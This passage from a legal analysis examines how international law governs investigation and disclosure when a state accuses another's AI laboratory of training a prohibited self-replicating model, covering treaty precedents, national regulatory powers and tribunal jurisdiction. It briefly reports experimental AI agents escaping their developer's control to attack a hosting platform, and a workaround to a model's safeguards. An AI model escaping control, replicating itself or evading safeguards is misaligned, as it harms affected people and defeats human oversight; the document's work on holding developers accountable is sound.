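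Requiring evidence is a better protection. *Ukraine v. Russia* excludes unsubstantiated allegations, and Article 11 requires the requesting state to document its grounds. A host state could also decline to reopen a finished inquiry when a new letter only repeats the old one, but it should have to give written reasons for refusing. Otherwise it could keep asking for better evidence, as the Liverpool customs authorities did until the ship had left.

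Investigating an accusation is separate from disclosing what the investigation finds, and the fear that a company's secrets will be exposed comes partly from confusing the two. None of these precedents gives the accusing state's officials a right to enter the company's premises or read its files. The host state's own investigators would examine the model and the logs. Some risk remains, because competitors can learn something even from a short finding that a model lacks a certain capability, and a company may not trust its own government to keep its secrets. Independent testers bound by confidentiality could reduce that risk, though they would need enough access to reach a reliable conclusion.

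A detailed accusation can also harm the state that makes it. The letter may reveal an informant inside the laboratory or a method of intercepting traffic, and the host state could then cut off that source. Some governments will therefore send a vague letter even when they hold much better evidence. The host state cannot be at fault for ignoring evidence it never received, unless its own officials already had enough information to recognise the danger.

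## What the host state must tell the accusing state, and what it may withhold

Under general international law, a host state that investigates an AI developer can usually refuse to give the accusing state its inspectors' file, including any training logs and test results. A duty to investigate is separate from a duty to disclose evidence to another state, and states that wanted both have tended to write both into a treaty, as they did for air accidents. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) inferred a duty to reply to reports of illegal fishing, but it required the flag state only to say what action it had taken. A flag state could probably satisfy that duty by reporting that it had inspected the boat and fined the owner, without sharing any of its evidence.

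A host state has legitimate reasons to withhold its investigation file. The file may identify engineers who spoke in confidence, describe trade secrets, or contain evidence for a prosecution. If officials had to give a rival state the file after every investigation, they would probably investigate less or write less down. But if the host state discloses nothing, the accusing state cannot tell whether the host investigated carefully or not at all.

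### Notice, consultation and exchange

The Prevention Articles contain the most detailed general rules on disclosure, and the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) explains each of them. Under Article 8, a host state whose risk assessment indicates a risk of significant harm to another country must notify that country in good time and send it the assessment and the available technical information behind it. The rule covers private projects as well as the state's own. "Available" limits the duty to information already developed about the activity, but the host state must send its analysis as well as the raw data. It must then wait up to six months for a response before deciding whether to authorise the activity, which is a long time for a developer that releases several models a year.

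The duty to notify under Article 8 begins only when an assessment finds a risk. If the inspectors conclude that the model cannot copy itself, Article 8 does not require the host state to tell the accusing state anything. The accusing state would have to rely on Article 11, under which a host state that rejects a documented request must document its reasons.

Article 9 requires the two states to consult on preventive measures if either asks. They must agree at the start on a reasonable time frame and negotiate in good faith. The Commission quotes the *Lake Lanoux* arbitration between France and Spain, which held that consultations must be genuine and not "mere formalities". If the talks fail, the host state may still let the activity go ahead, provided it takes the accusing state's interests into account. The accusing state can use consultations to question the host government, but Article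 9 does not entitle it to see the documents behind the answers.

Article 12 comes closest to a continuing duty to share evidence. While the activity is under way, both states must exchange all available information relevant to preventing the harm or reducing the risk. The accusing state should therefore hand over its records of odd network traffic if they would help the host state contain a model. The exchange continues after the activity ends if something dangerous remains. The Commission gives the example of nuclear waste, and a trained model on a laboratory's disks seems comparable, so a laboratory could not easily argue that the exchange should stop when training does.

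The host state has to share only information that bears on prevention. Who approved the training run and whether the company lied to its regulator may matter most in a dispute about blame, but knowing this may do little to reduce future risk. A host state could therefore meet its duty by giving a full account of how it secured the model, without disclosing how the model came to exist.

### How much of this is custom

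In *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, Pemmaraju (2023), who was the International Law Commission's special rapporteur on the subject, notes that the UN General Assembly "took note" of the Prevention Articles. The Commission's web page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in 2015, lists no treaty based on them. An accusing state that relies on a rule in the Articles therefore needs to show that the rule is also customary law.

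The duties to notify and consult have the best support. The Commission traces the duty to warn to *Corfu Channel*, where the International Court of Justice based it on "elementary considerations of humanity", and also finds it in river treaties, OECD resolutions of the 1970s and the 1992 Rio Declaration. In the case about Costa Rica's road, the court said that a state whose assessment confirms a risk of significant harm must notify and consult the affected state, where that is necessary to decide on preventive measures. The Commission also considers the duty to notify well established in environmental emergencies.

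The legal basis for the rest is weaker. The Commission describes the exchange of information under Article 12 as fairly common in environmental conventions, which is weaker evidence of a general custom. The six-month pause looks more like the Commission's own design than existing custom. In 2025 the Institute of International Law listed notification, information and consultation as duties under general international law, and applied them whenever a state becomes aware of a risk, with or without an assessment. That wording would fit a government that learns of a danger from a foreign accusation, but the resolution covers only the environment outside national territory. All this custom developed in response to environmental harm, so the doubts about whether the duty of prevention covers AI models also apply to disclosure.

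### Pointing to the company's own report

A host state might respond to a request for information by pointing to the developer's published safety report. Uruguay tried something similar in *Pulp Mills*. The joint river commission, CARU, had asked it several times for information about the Spanish company's mill. In May 2003 Uruguay sent a public summary of the mill's environmental assessment. CARU found this inadequate and asked twice more. Uruguay also argued at the hearings that representatives of the two companies had told CARU about both mills before Uruguay licensed them.

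The International Court of Justice held that information from the companies or other non-governmental sources did not relieve Uruguay of its own duty to inform CARU. It cited its 2008 judgment in a dispute between Djibouti and France. The treaty in that case required a state to give reasons for refusing legal assistance, and the Court held that reasons Djibouti learned through the press did not meet this requirement.

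By analogy, a host state with a duty to inform does not fulfil it by sending a link to the developer's website. There are also practical problems with relying on a published report. It usually describes a model the company has released, whereas the accusation may concern an unreleased one. The company chose what to publish, and no government has vouched for it. If the report is false, the accusing state has been misled by a company that had no duty to inform it.

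The host state can still use the company's work. The International Law Commission accepts that operators normally carry out risk assessments, but presumes that the state will designate an authority to evaluate them and will accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions. A regulator could check the developer's report against the logs, repeat the important tests and send the result through diplomatic channels as the government's own finding. *Pulp Mills* helps an accusing state only if the host state has a duty to inform. In that case the duty came from the 1975 river treaty, and no treaty yet imposes one for AI.

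### Disclosure by agreement at Trail

In *Trail Smelter*, the dispute over fumes from a Canadian plant, the United States obtained, by agreement and in stages, far more information than any general rule would have given it. UNRIAA's *Trail smelter case (United States, Canada)* (1952) contains the text of the 1935 convention and both awards.

Under the convention, each government had nine months to give the other a statement of facts with its supporting evidence, and then six months to answer. Each could appoint a scientist to help the tribunal, which could take evidence on oath and make its own investigations. The convention expressly let investigators for either government visit the properties where damage was alleged, which meant American farms and forests, but it did not mention the smelter. The arbitrators did inspect the smelter in July 1937. The company's consent seems to have mattered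 from the beginning, because a telegram published by the U.S. Department of State suggests that signature of the convention waited on a decision by the company's directors.

By 1938 the arbitrators had heard months of evidence and still thought the data inadequate for a permanent solution. They ordered an experiment lasting up to three growing seasons and put the two governments' scientists, Reginald Dean and Robert Swain, in charge as technical consultants. Dean and Swain could require the smelter to report regularly on how it operated, in whatever form they chose. They could also place instruments on both sides of the border and direct how the smelter ran. Canada paid for the work, and both governments received the 374-page report.

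The permanent regime of 1941 required the smelter to preserve the original instrument readings and keep tables of sulphur dioxide concentrations on file. The smelter also had to send both governments a monthly summary of its operations, including daily sulphur balances. If it used an exception that allowed higher emissions in favourable weather, it had to send them a record of the circumstances within a month. The tribunal gave investigators appointed by either government the right to inspect the smelter's operations "at all reasonable times", though it strongly hoped that the two governments' investigators would go together.

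An AI treaty could use the same division. The laboratory would keep the full logs, both governments would receive regular summaries, and inspectors could compare the two. But the smelter had much less to lose from disclosure. Nobody could build a rival plant from its monthly sulphur figures, while someone who copies a model has the product itself. The arbitrators also pointed out that Canada might someday complain about an American company, which gave both governments a reason to agree on rules they could accept as either accuser or host. Two states with leading AI developers have a similar incentive. A state with none cannot offer this reciprocity and may have to bargain with something else.

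### What the host state may keep back

Article 14 of the Prevention Articles lets a host state withhold information that is vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, or that concerns intellectual property. It must still co-operate in good faith and provide as much information as the circumstances allow. The wording is uneven, since "vital" does not seem to apply to intellectual property. Read literally, the exception could cover almost every document in an AI laboratory. The International Law Commission evidently did not intend this, because it called the exception narrow and expected a state that withholds details to offer, for example, a general description of the risk and of the type and extent of the possible harm. A reply consisting of the words "national security" would not be enough. However, the article relies on good faith and sets up no body to check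 whether a secret is really vital. (Secrecy claims before a tribunal raise separate problems.)

The case for withholding is strongest for model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. Anyone with a copy can run the model, remove its safeguards and pass it on, and no later promise of confidentiality can undo that. The accusing state would also learn little by looking at the weights, because finding out whether the model can copy itself requires running it. The host state can protect the weights completely and still allow tests of the model.

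Deciding what to disclose from training logs is harder. The logs can show when a run took place, how much computing power it used and what the developers were trying to teach the model, which are often the facts in dispute, but they also reveal methods that competitors would pay a great deal to know. Good faith seems to require the host state to disclose the facts without the methods where it can, for example by giving the dates and total computation but removing the settings that made the training efficient.

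Evaluation results are the hardest material for a host state to justify withholding in full. If the treaty prohibits self-replication, the accusing state needs to know whether the model replicated itself, in how many attempts and with how much human help. The host state can more easily justify withholding the exact prompts and tools that produced the behaviour, because they could be used to repeat it. It can report the outcome and describe the test in general terms.

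Security details, such as where the laboratory stores the weights and who can reach them, would help a thief more than an accuser, so the host state can usually keep them secret unless the model has escaped. Article 17 requires a host state to notify without delay the countries likely to be affected by an emergency, and to give them all relevant and available information. The Commission's commentary describes Article 14 as an exception to Articles 8, 12 and 13 and does not mention Article 17. An accusing state could therefore argue that Article 14's protection for secrets does not apply in an emergency, and that the host state must disclose whatever the accusing state's network operators need to recognise and block the model, even if this reveals how the laboratory's defences failed.

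### Four ways to disclose

A host state that decides to answer can choose among several forms of disclosure. The table compares them in the case of the laboratory that may have trained a self-replicating model.

| Form | What it can prove | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoned finding | The government's official position and how it reached it | Little beyond the conclusion and the methods of inquiry |
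| Redacted records | Particular facts, such as the date and size of a training run | Some commercial information, and clues about what is missing |
| Inspection by a neutral expert | Whether a specific model behaves as alleged | Secrets to the expert, but few to the accusing state |
| Direct access | What the accusing state's own officials see and test | Potentially everything in the areas they enter |

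A reasoned finding is useful if the reasons are specific. A host state that writes only "We found no breach" commits itself to very little. If it writes that three inspectors tested a named model on given dates, that the model failed to copy itself in 200 attempts, and that the inspectors compared the training records with the data centre's electricity use, the accusing state can look for errors, and a leaked document or a former employee could later disprove the claims. But the accusing state is still relying on the word of a government that may want to protect a valuable company.

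Redacting records only slightly reduces the accusing state's need to trust the host state, because the host state decides what to remove. Cryptographic fingerprints held by the regulator would help only if the developer had computed them separately for small parts of each log, since blacking out a line changes the fingerprint of the whole file. Even then, the fingerprints could not show that the original log was accurate or that no other log existed.

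In a serious dispute, a neutral expert seems the best compromise. The two governments could agree on the questions in advance, and the expert could run the tests on the laboratory's own machines so that the weights never left the building. The expert would then report the answers and any limits on access. The main danger is that the laboratory could present a harmless model in place of the suspect one. An early order to preserve the model and record its fingerprint would make this substitution harder.

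A treaty could adapt a procedure from the Prevention Articles for this purpose. Under Article 19, if the two states cannot agree within six months on how to settle a dispute, either can demand a fact-finding commission, with one member from each side and a chair of another nationality. A state cannot block the commission by refusing to name its member, because the other can then ask the UN Secretary-General to appoint a single neutral commissioner. Commissions of this kind can usually hear witnesses and visit sites. But the states need only consider its report in good faith, and an AI treaty would need a much shorter deadline than six months.

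Direct access gives the accusing state the most confidence, and some treaties provide it. The 1975 river treaty let a notified country inspect the other's works to see whether they matched the plans. In an AI laboratory, however, the visiting officials might come from a state with a competing developer, and they could learn a good deal about training methods without copying a file. Their conclusions might also fail to persuade other governments, which would know that the accuser had inspected the evidence for its own accusation. Less intrusive steps can come first, like the clarification requests that parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention may make to one another.

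### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China host many of the leading AI developers, so an agreement between them on disclosure would matter more than almost any other. In May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors (GCSP, *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, 2026). After a summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

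The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Donald Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement.

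These reported terms do not oblige either government to investigate a company, answer an accusation or share evidence. A channel would let Washington send Beijing a warning within minutes, but Beijing could acknowledge it and say no more. The term "incident" may also cover only something that has already gone wrong, such as a model loose on the internet, and not a suspicion that a laboratory has secretly trained a prohibited system.

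Informality alone would not prevent the announcements from binding the American and Chinese governments. In *Pulp Mills*, the International Court of Justice considered an understanding between the foreign ministers of Argentina and Uruguay that was recorded only in the minutes of a CARU meeting. Uruguay had agreed to provide information about the construction of the Spanish company's mill. The court held that the understanding bound both countries to the extent that they had consented to it, whatever its name or form. If the American and Chinese officials who set up the channel recorded a promise to supply particular information, that promise could bind their governments even without a formal treaty.

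States would have to agree on what information the host state must provide. The International Law Commission cites the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which requires a state to report the time and place of the accident, the facility involved, the assumed or established cause, and the protective measures taken or planned. A similar rule for AI could require the host state to report the name of the model, the data centre where it ran, what it did, and whether anyone still controls it.

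## What powers host states have over AI developers

A tribunal judging a host state's diligence will ask what the government could have done about the developer. That depends largely on domestic law, because officials usually need statutory authority to demand a training log or test a model against a company's wishes. As of December 2026, these powers vary widely among the main host states. The European Union has the clearest written power to examine a general-purpose model, and China has the broadest control over companies on its territory. The United Kingdom relies mostly on developers' consent. The United States government took two models off the market in a single evening, but Congress has passed no law on what frontier developers must disclose to the government.

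### Voluntary access in the United States

The main federal arrangement comes from *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework through which a developer can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. According to a Just Security essay, the administration could not lawfully have imposed either without a statute to rely on, and the order cites none.

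This access would do little to settle the accusation that the laboratory trained a self-replicating model. A developer hiding a prohibited system has no reason to volunteer it, and an access period counted back from the release date cannot be set if the company never plans to release the model. The order provides for access to models but does not mention training logs or staff.

The United States once had a stronger rule than the new framework, a mandatory Biden-era requirement that Trump revoked on 20 January 2025 (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*). An accusing state could cite that requirement as proof that compulsory reporting was feasible. Congress has considered replacements, including a July bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Eleven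 AI bills cleared committee over the summer, including one with provisions for incident reporting and outside audits, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The Trump administration completed the voluntary framework around 1 August and has kept it secret. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued on 1 September to obtain its text and legal basis, according to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework itself. The government's grounds included national security and confidential commercial information, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

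Those grounds concern release to the public, so they would not prevent a confidential reply to another government. But the June order makes model access subject to nondisclosure requirements, and the US government may have promised developers more secrecy than an accusing state would want. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) says it is unknown whether the framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments.

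### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not easily separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone.

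Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy Anthropic's models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a way round Fable's safeguards. It complied with the directive, although it said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness.

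In late June the Commerce Department let approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter in which the department noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols and standards. The department then lifted the remaining controls, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively.

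Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department had often sent such letters about semiconductor exports to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. According to S&P Global (2026), he added that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the June order. His remark supports the Center for American Progress' argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only.

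The episode is strong evidence of capacity, because the United States acted within hours, under existing statutes, against a company that disagreed. The United States might still argue that its courts would have struck the order down. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the legal basis novel and uncertain. The regulation that Lutnick cited deals with military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, while his order covered all foreign nationals. A person who sends Fable a question receives an answer, never the model's weights or code, so it is hard to argue that Anthropic has "released" its technology to that person. One company sued over the order on 23 June. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress had already asked Lutnick for his legal authority and for the technical evaluations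 behind the decision. But a tribunal would probably give these doubts little weight unless an American court had ruled against the order, since the government maintained that it had the power.

### Stopping a release and obtaining evidence

The power to stop a release does not give investigators the information they need about what a company has already done. As reported, the June letter restricted access to the two models but did not require Anthropic to produce its training logs or make its engineers available. A company could comply fully with such an order and still delete its records.

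Export controls are also poorly suited to a model that stays inside the laboratory that developed it. They restrict transfers to foreigners, so a laboratory with only American staff could keep training a prohibited system inside the United States. The export control statute lets the Commerce Department require records and issue subpoenas to enforce export rules. Those powers would help officials find out who received a model, but would be much less help in determining whether it could copy itself.

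A government that can restrict a company's activities can use that power as leverage to obtain evidence. It could refuse to lift a restriction until the company hands over its logs, much as the restoration of Fable followed commitments by Anthropic. This works best when the restriction is causing the company to lose sales. A laboratory with an unreleased prototype has little to lose. A company that negotiates over its own evidence can also offer only the parts that make it look good.

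California's dealings with OpenAI show how much slower getting evidence can be. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and had served an investigative subpoena by 2 October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that Bonta sued the company on 16 November, accusing it of stonewalling state investigations.

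The accusation of stonewalling is unproven, and a company may have good reasons to contest a broad subpoena. Even so, the US federal government removed two models from the world market in an evening, while California was in court more than six weeks after demanding answers. The models in the California case were experimental, so an order against public release would not have applied to them.

### What California and New York require

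California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The largest developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries are probably the most useful to an accusing state, because they cover unreleased models. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

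New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act depends mainly on what the developer chooses to recognise and report. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, found companies' voluntary reports insufficient and has called for mandatory incident reporting combined with an ability to investigate serious incidents.

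### The European Union, China and the United Kingdom

The EU's AI Act has bound providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the rules began have until August 2027 to comply. Article 91 lets the Commission demand a provider's technical documentation, which covers the training process and the computing power used, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. If that information is not enough, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, with access that can extend to the source code. It can fine a provider that refuses access or supplies misleading information up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

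These powers may not reach the laboratory's model, because Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a provider puts a model on the market. The Commission could still argue that the duties for the riskiest models begin during training, since a provider must notify it within two weeks of knowing that a model will reach the Act's computing threshold. A laboratory that never intended to sell the model would dispute this.

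If France were the host state, the European Commission would hold most of the legal powers to examine a French developer's general-purpose model. French authorities can ask the Commission to use those powers but cannot order it to. A red-line treaty should therefore bind the European Union as well as its member states.

An EU member state that makes an accusation may be able to learn about an American model without the US government's help, because the AI Act applies to models placed on the EU market wherever their developers are based. Companies also sometimes agree to give foreign authorities access. According to PPC Land, the European Commission confirmed on 1 June that Anthropic had agreed to give it access to Mythos.

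China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public, but not research that a company has yet to offer. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must file its algorithm with the authorities and pass a security assessment. Article 19 requires providers to co-operate with inspections and to explain their training data and how their algorithms work. Other laws cover unreleased research. Under Article 35 of the Data Security Law, organisations must co-operate when public security or state security bodies seek data for a national security or criminal inquiry. A claim by the Chinese government that it lacked the means to investigate a laboratory in China would therefore be very hard to believe.

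The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute is part of a government department and probably has more experience of testing frontier models than most regulators. Anthropic says the institute helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. But it tests by agreement with developers and has no statutory power of its own to compel them. The Information Commissioner can demand documents and inspect premises under data protection law, though only where personal data is involved.

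| Authority | What it can demand | How quickly | Penalty | Passing it to a foreign government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Model access if the developer volunteers it; export licences; records by subpoena under general laws | Up to 30 days before release; an export letter applies at once; subpoenas may take months | None stated in the June order for declining access; criminal and civil penalties under export law | Framework terms are secret |
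| California | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger; summaries usually quarterly | Up to $1 million per violation | Foreign governments are not among the listed recipients |
| New York, from January 2027 | Incident reports | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Law not yet in force |
| European Union | Documents, information and access to the model | By the deadline in each request | Up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million | Allowed under a confidentiality arrangement |
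| China | Filings, security assessments and explanations; data for security inquiries | Assessment before public launch; otherwise on request | Fines, correction orders and suspension of service | Companies need state approval to send data to foreign courts or police |
| United Kingdom (AI Security Institute) | Whatever the developer agrees to | By agreement | None | Depends on the agreement |

### Whether the evidence can leave the country

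Only the EU has a provision written for sharing confidential information about AI developers with other states. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange such information with foreign regulators if an arrangement guarantees adequate confidentiality. Elsewhere, an accusing state would have to use channels designed for other matters. Mutual legal assistance treaties let prosecutors obtain evidence for one another, but generally only for a criminal investigation. They would become much more useful if a red-line treaty required its parties to criminalize the prohibited conduct.

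American law also lets a foreign state seek evidence without going through the executive branch. Under section 1782 of title 28 of the US Code, the state can ask a federal court to order a person in the court's district to produce evidence for a foreign or international tribunal. The Gambia used this provision to seek records from Facebook for its genocide case against Myanmar at the International Court of Justice. A magistrate judge ordered much of the disclosure in 2021, but a district judge then set aside part of the order because an American privacy statute protected the communications. An accusing state could seek evidence from an AI developer in the same way if it had a case before a tribunal or could show that one was coming.

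### Why weak domestic law does not excuse a breach

A host state that lacks these powers may say that its own law left it unable to act. Two of the Articles on State Responsibility remove most of that defence. Under Article 3, international law alone determines whether a state's conduct is wrongful, even if the conduct was lawful under domestic law. Under Article 32, a state that is responsible for a wrongful act cannot cite domestic law to justify failing to end the breach or make reparation.

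The principle is much older than the Articles. In 1921 Germany, citing its own neutrality orders, refused to let the steamship *Wimbledon* carry munitions for Poland through the Kiel Canal. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, held in 1923 that those orders could not override the Treaty of Versailles, which had opened the canal to ships of all nations at peace with Germany.

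Suppose a treaty requires the host state to investigate documented allegations, but the laboratory refuses to give the regulator its logs and no statute lets the regulator compel disclosure. Under Article 3, the failure to investigate is still a breach. If a tribunal then orders an investigation, Article 32 bars the government from using the lack of a statute as an excuse, so it must get one passed.

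Domestic law can still prevent a country from meeting its international obligations. In 2004 the ICJ required the United States to review the convictions of 51 Mexicans, most of whom had not been told of their right to consular help. The US Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that American courts could not enforce that judgment without legislation, and Texas executed one of the men. The ICJ found in 2009 that the United States had breached an order to prevent the execution. The United States would likewise be responsible if California withheld evidence that the federal government had promised to disclose, because international law holds a country responsible for the acts of its regional governments.

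A host state has a better argument when it owes only due diligence. It can say that diligence requires reasonable means, and that a power the legislature never granted is not one of its means. Because this argument denies that any breach occurred, Article 3 alone would not defeat it.

A state usually cannot excuse a failure to act by pointing to gaps in its own law, because passing a law is one of the means available to it. Article 5 of the Prevention Articles requires states to take the necessary legislative and administrative action, including setting up suitable monitoring. In the *Genocide* case, the ICJ accepted that a state's capacity depends partly on legal limits, but the limits it mentioned were those of international law. The *Alabama* tribunal rejected Britain's plea that its domestic law was too weak. The monitoring standard in *Pulp Mills* would also have little effect if a state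 could avoid it by giving its regulator no power to monitor.

A government that has a bill before parliament three months after joining a treaty is in a much better position than one that has done nothing for five years. Even a small country could require data-centre operators to identify their customers and keep records, which costs far less than a testing institute. *From Compute to Coercion* proposes duties of this kind for cloud companies, scaled to the severity of the harm, the company's control over the infrastructure and the means reasonably available.

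### Trade secrets, privilege and constitutional rights

A US federal employee who discloses trade secrets without legal authorisation commits a crime, so officials cannot freely send a developer's files abroad. A statute implementing a red-line treaty could provide that authorisation, but the government might then have to compensate the developer. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court treated a pesticide company's confidential data as property and held that disclosing it after a statutory promise of secrecy could entitle the company to compensation.

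Legal privilege covers less than companies sometimes suggest. It protects confidential communications with a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, but not the underlying facts, so an ordinary training log does not become privileged when someone later sends it to a lawyer. But if a laboratory responds to an accusation by hiring a law firm to interview its engineers, the firm's notes would probably be protected. Government investigators should therefore conduct their own interviews.

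Constitutional rights affect the power to investigate and the power to stop a release differently. The Fourth Amendment generally requires investigators to get a warrant before searching business premises, and to give a company the chance to contest a demand for records before a neutral decision-maker. These requirements explain some of the delay in investigations. Engineers can invoke the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination, though their company cannot, so prosecutors may have to grant them immunity to make them testify. The First Amendment is a greater threat to the power to stop a release. It is unclear whether model weights count as speech, but *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle 2026) argues that any licensing regime should include free-speech protections regardless.

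A state can investigate diligently even if safeguards slow the investigation by a few weeks, particularly if an early preservation order protects the logs until a judge decides who may read them.

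## What a tribunal can do when the host state produces nothing

An accusing state that gets no useful answer to its letters may want a court to settle the matter. The ICJ can hear the case only if both governments consent, which the United States and China have mostly avoided doing.

### Whether any court could hear the case

A government can consent in advance to the ICJ hearing a wide range of disputes by filing a declaration that accepts the court's compulsory jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its declaration in 1985, less than a year after the court decided that it could hear Nicaragua's complaint about the contras. The People's Republic of China has never filed one, and in 1972 it told the UN that it did not recognise the declaration the Nationalist government had made in 1946. The United Kingdom, Germany, Japan and Canada do accept compulsory jurisdiction, but with exceptions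 that a reluctant host state could try to use to avoid a case.

Two governments can also agree to take a single dispute to court. Britain first sued Albania over the Corfu Channel mines without Albania's agreement, after the UN Security Council had recommended that the two countries go to the International Court of Justice. The court rejected Albania's objection, and the two governments then signed a special agreement listing the questions for the judges. The court's *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949) reproduces that agreement. A host state protecting a valuable laboratory would have little reason to sign a similar agreement once it had been accused.

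The accusing state's best hope is therefore a disputes clause in the red-line treaty. Argentina was able to bring *Pulp Mills* because Article 60 of the river treaty let either country go to the International Court of Justice over any dispute about the treaty that direct negotiations could not settle. Such a clause gives the court jurisdiction only over disputes about the treaty that contains it. The court would not consider Argentina's complaints about noise and bad smells, because the river treaty did not deal with them. In Bosnia's case against Serbia, jurisdiction rested solely on Article IX of the Genocide Convention, so the court could not rule on other alleged breaches of international law, however grave. A state suing under a red-line treaty probably could not add a claim under the general duty of prevention.

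A suitable clause might read: "Any party may submit to the International Court of Justice a dispute about this treaty, including whether another party has properly investigated an allegation, if negotiations have not settled it within 60 days." The reference to investigations would stop a host state from arguing that there is nothing to litigate until somebody proves a prohibited system exists.

The United States and China might sign the treaty but reject its disputes clause. Both joined the Genocide Convention with reservations that keep disputes involving them out of the ICJ unless they consent to the particular case. In 2005 the United States also withdrew from the protocol under which Mexico had sued it over consular rights. Negotiators could forbid reservations to the disputes clause, but the two countries that matter most might then refuse to join. A compulsory fact-finding commission,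 like the one in Article 19 of the Prevention Articles, may be the most negotiators can get. Only states can be parties to ICJ cases, so a treaty that binds the European Union also needs an arbitration clause.

The International Court of Justice stressed in the *Genocide* judgment that obligations remain binding even where no tribunal can rule on them, so a host state still owes its duties when no court has jurisdiction over it. The accusing state would then have to rely on diplomacy and lawful pressure.

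Even with a good clause, a case can take many years. Bosnia sued in March 1993, and Serbia was still contesting jurisdiction in February 2007, when the International Court of Justice (2007) rejected its objections by ten votes to five in the judgment. An AI laboratory could replace its models many times in fourteen years, so the accusing state should ask at the outset for provisional measures, which are binding orders that protect the parties' rights until the judgment. In 2020 the court ordered Myanmar to preserve evidence relating to The Gambia's allegations of genocide. A similar order could require a host state to protect a laboratory's logs, although the accusing state would first have to show a plausible claim and an urgent risk.

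If the host state refuses to take part, the case can continue without it, as *Tehran Hostages* did when Iran stayed away and lost. But Article 53 of the court's Statute requires the judges to satisfy themselves that the claim is well founded in fact and law, so the state's absence does not prove what happened in the laboratory.

### Who has to prove what

Argentina argued that the river treaty took a precautionary approach, which required Uruguay to prove that the pulp mill was safe, or at least gave both countries an equal burden of proof. Uruguay replied that only an explicit treaty provision could have that effect.

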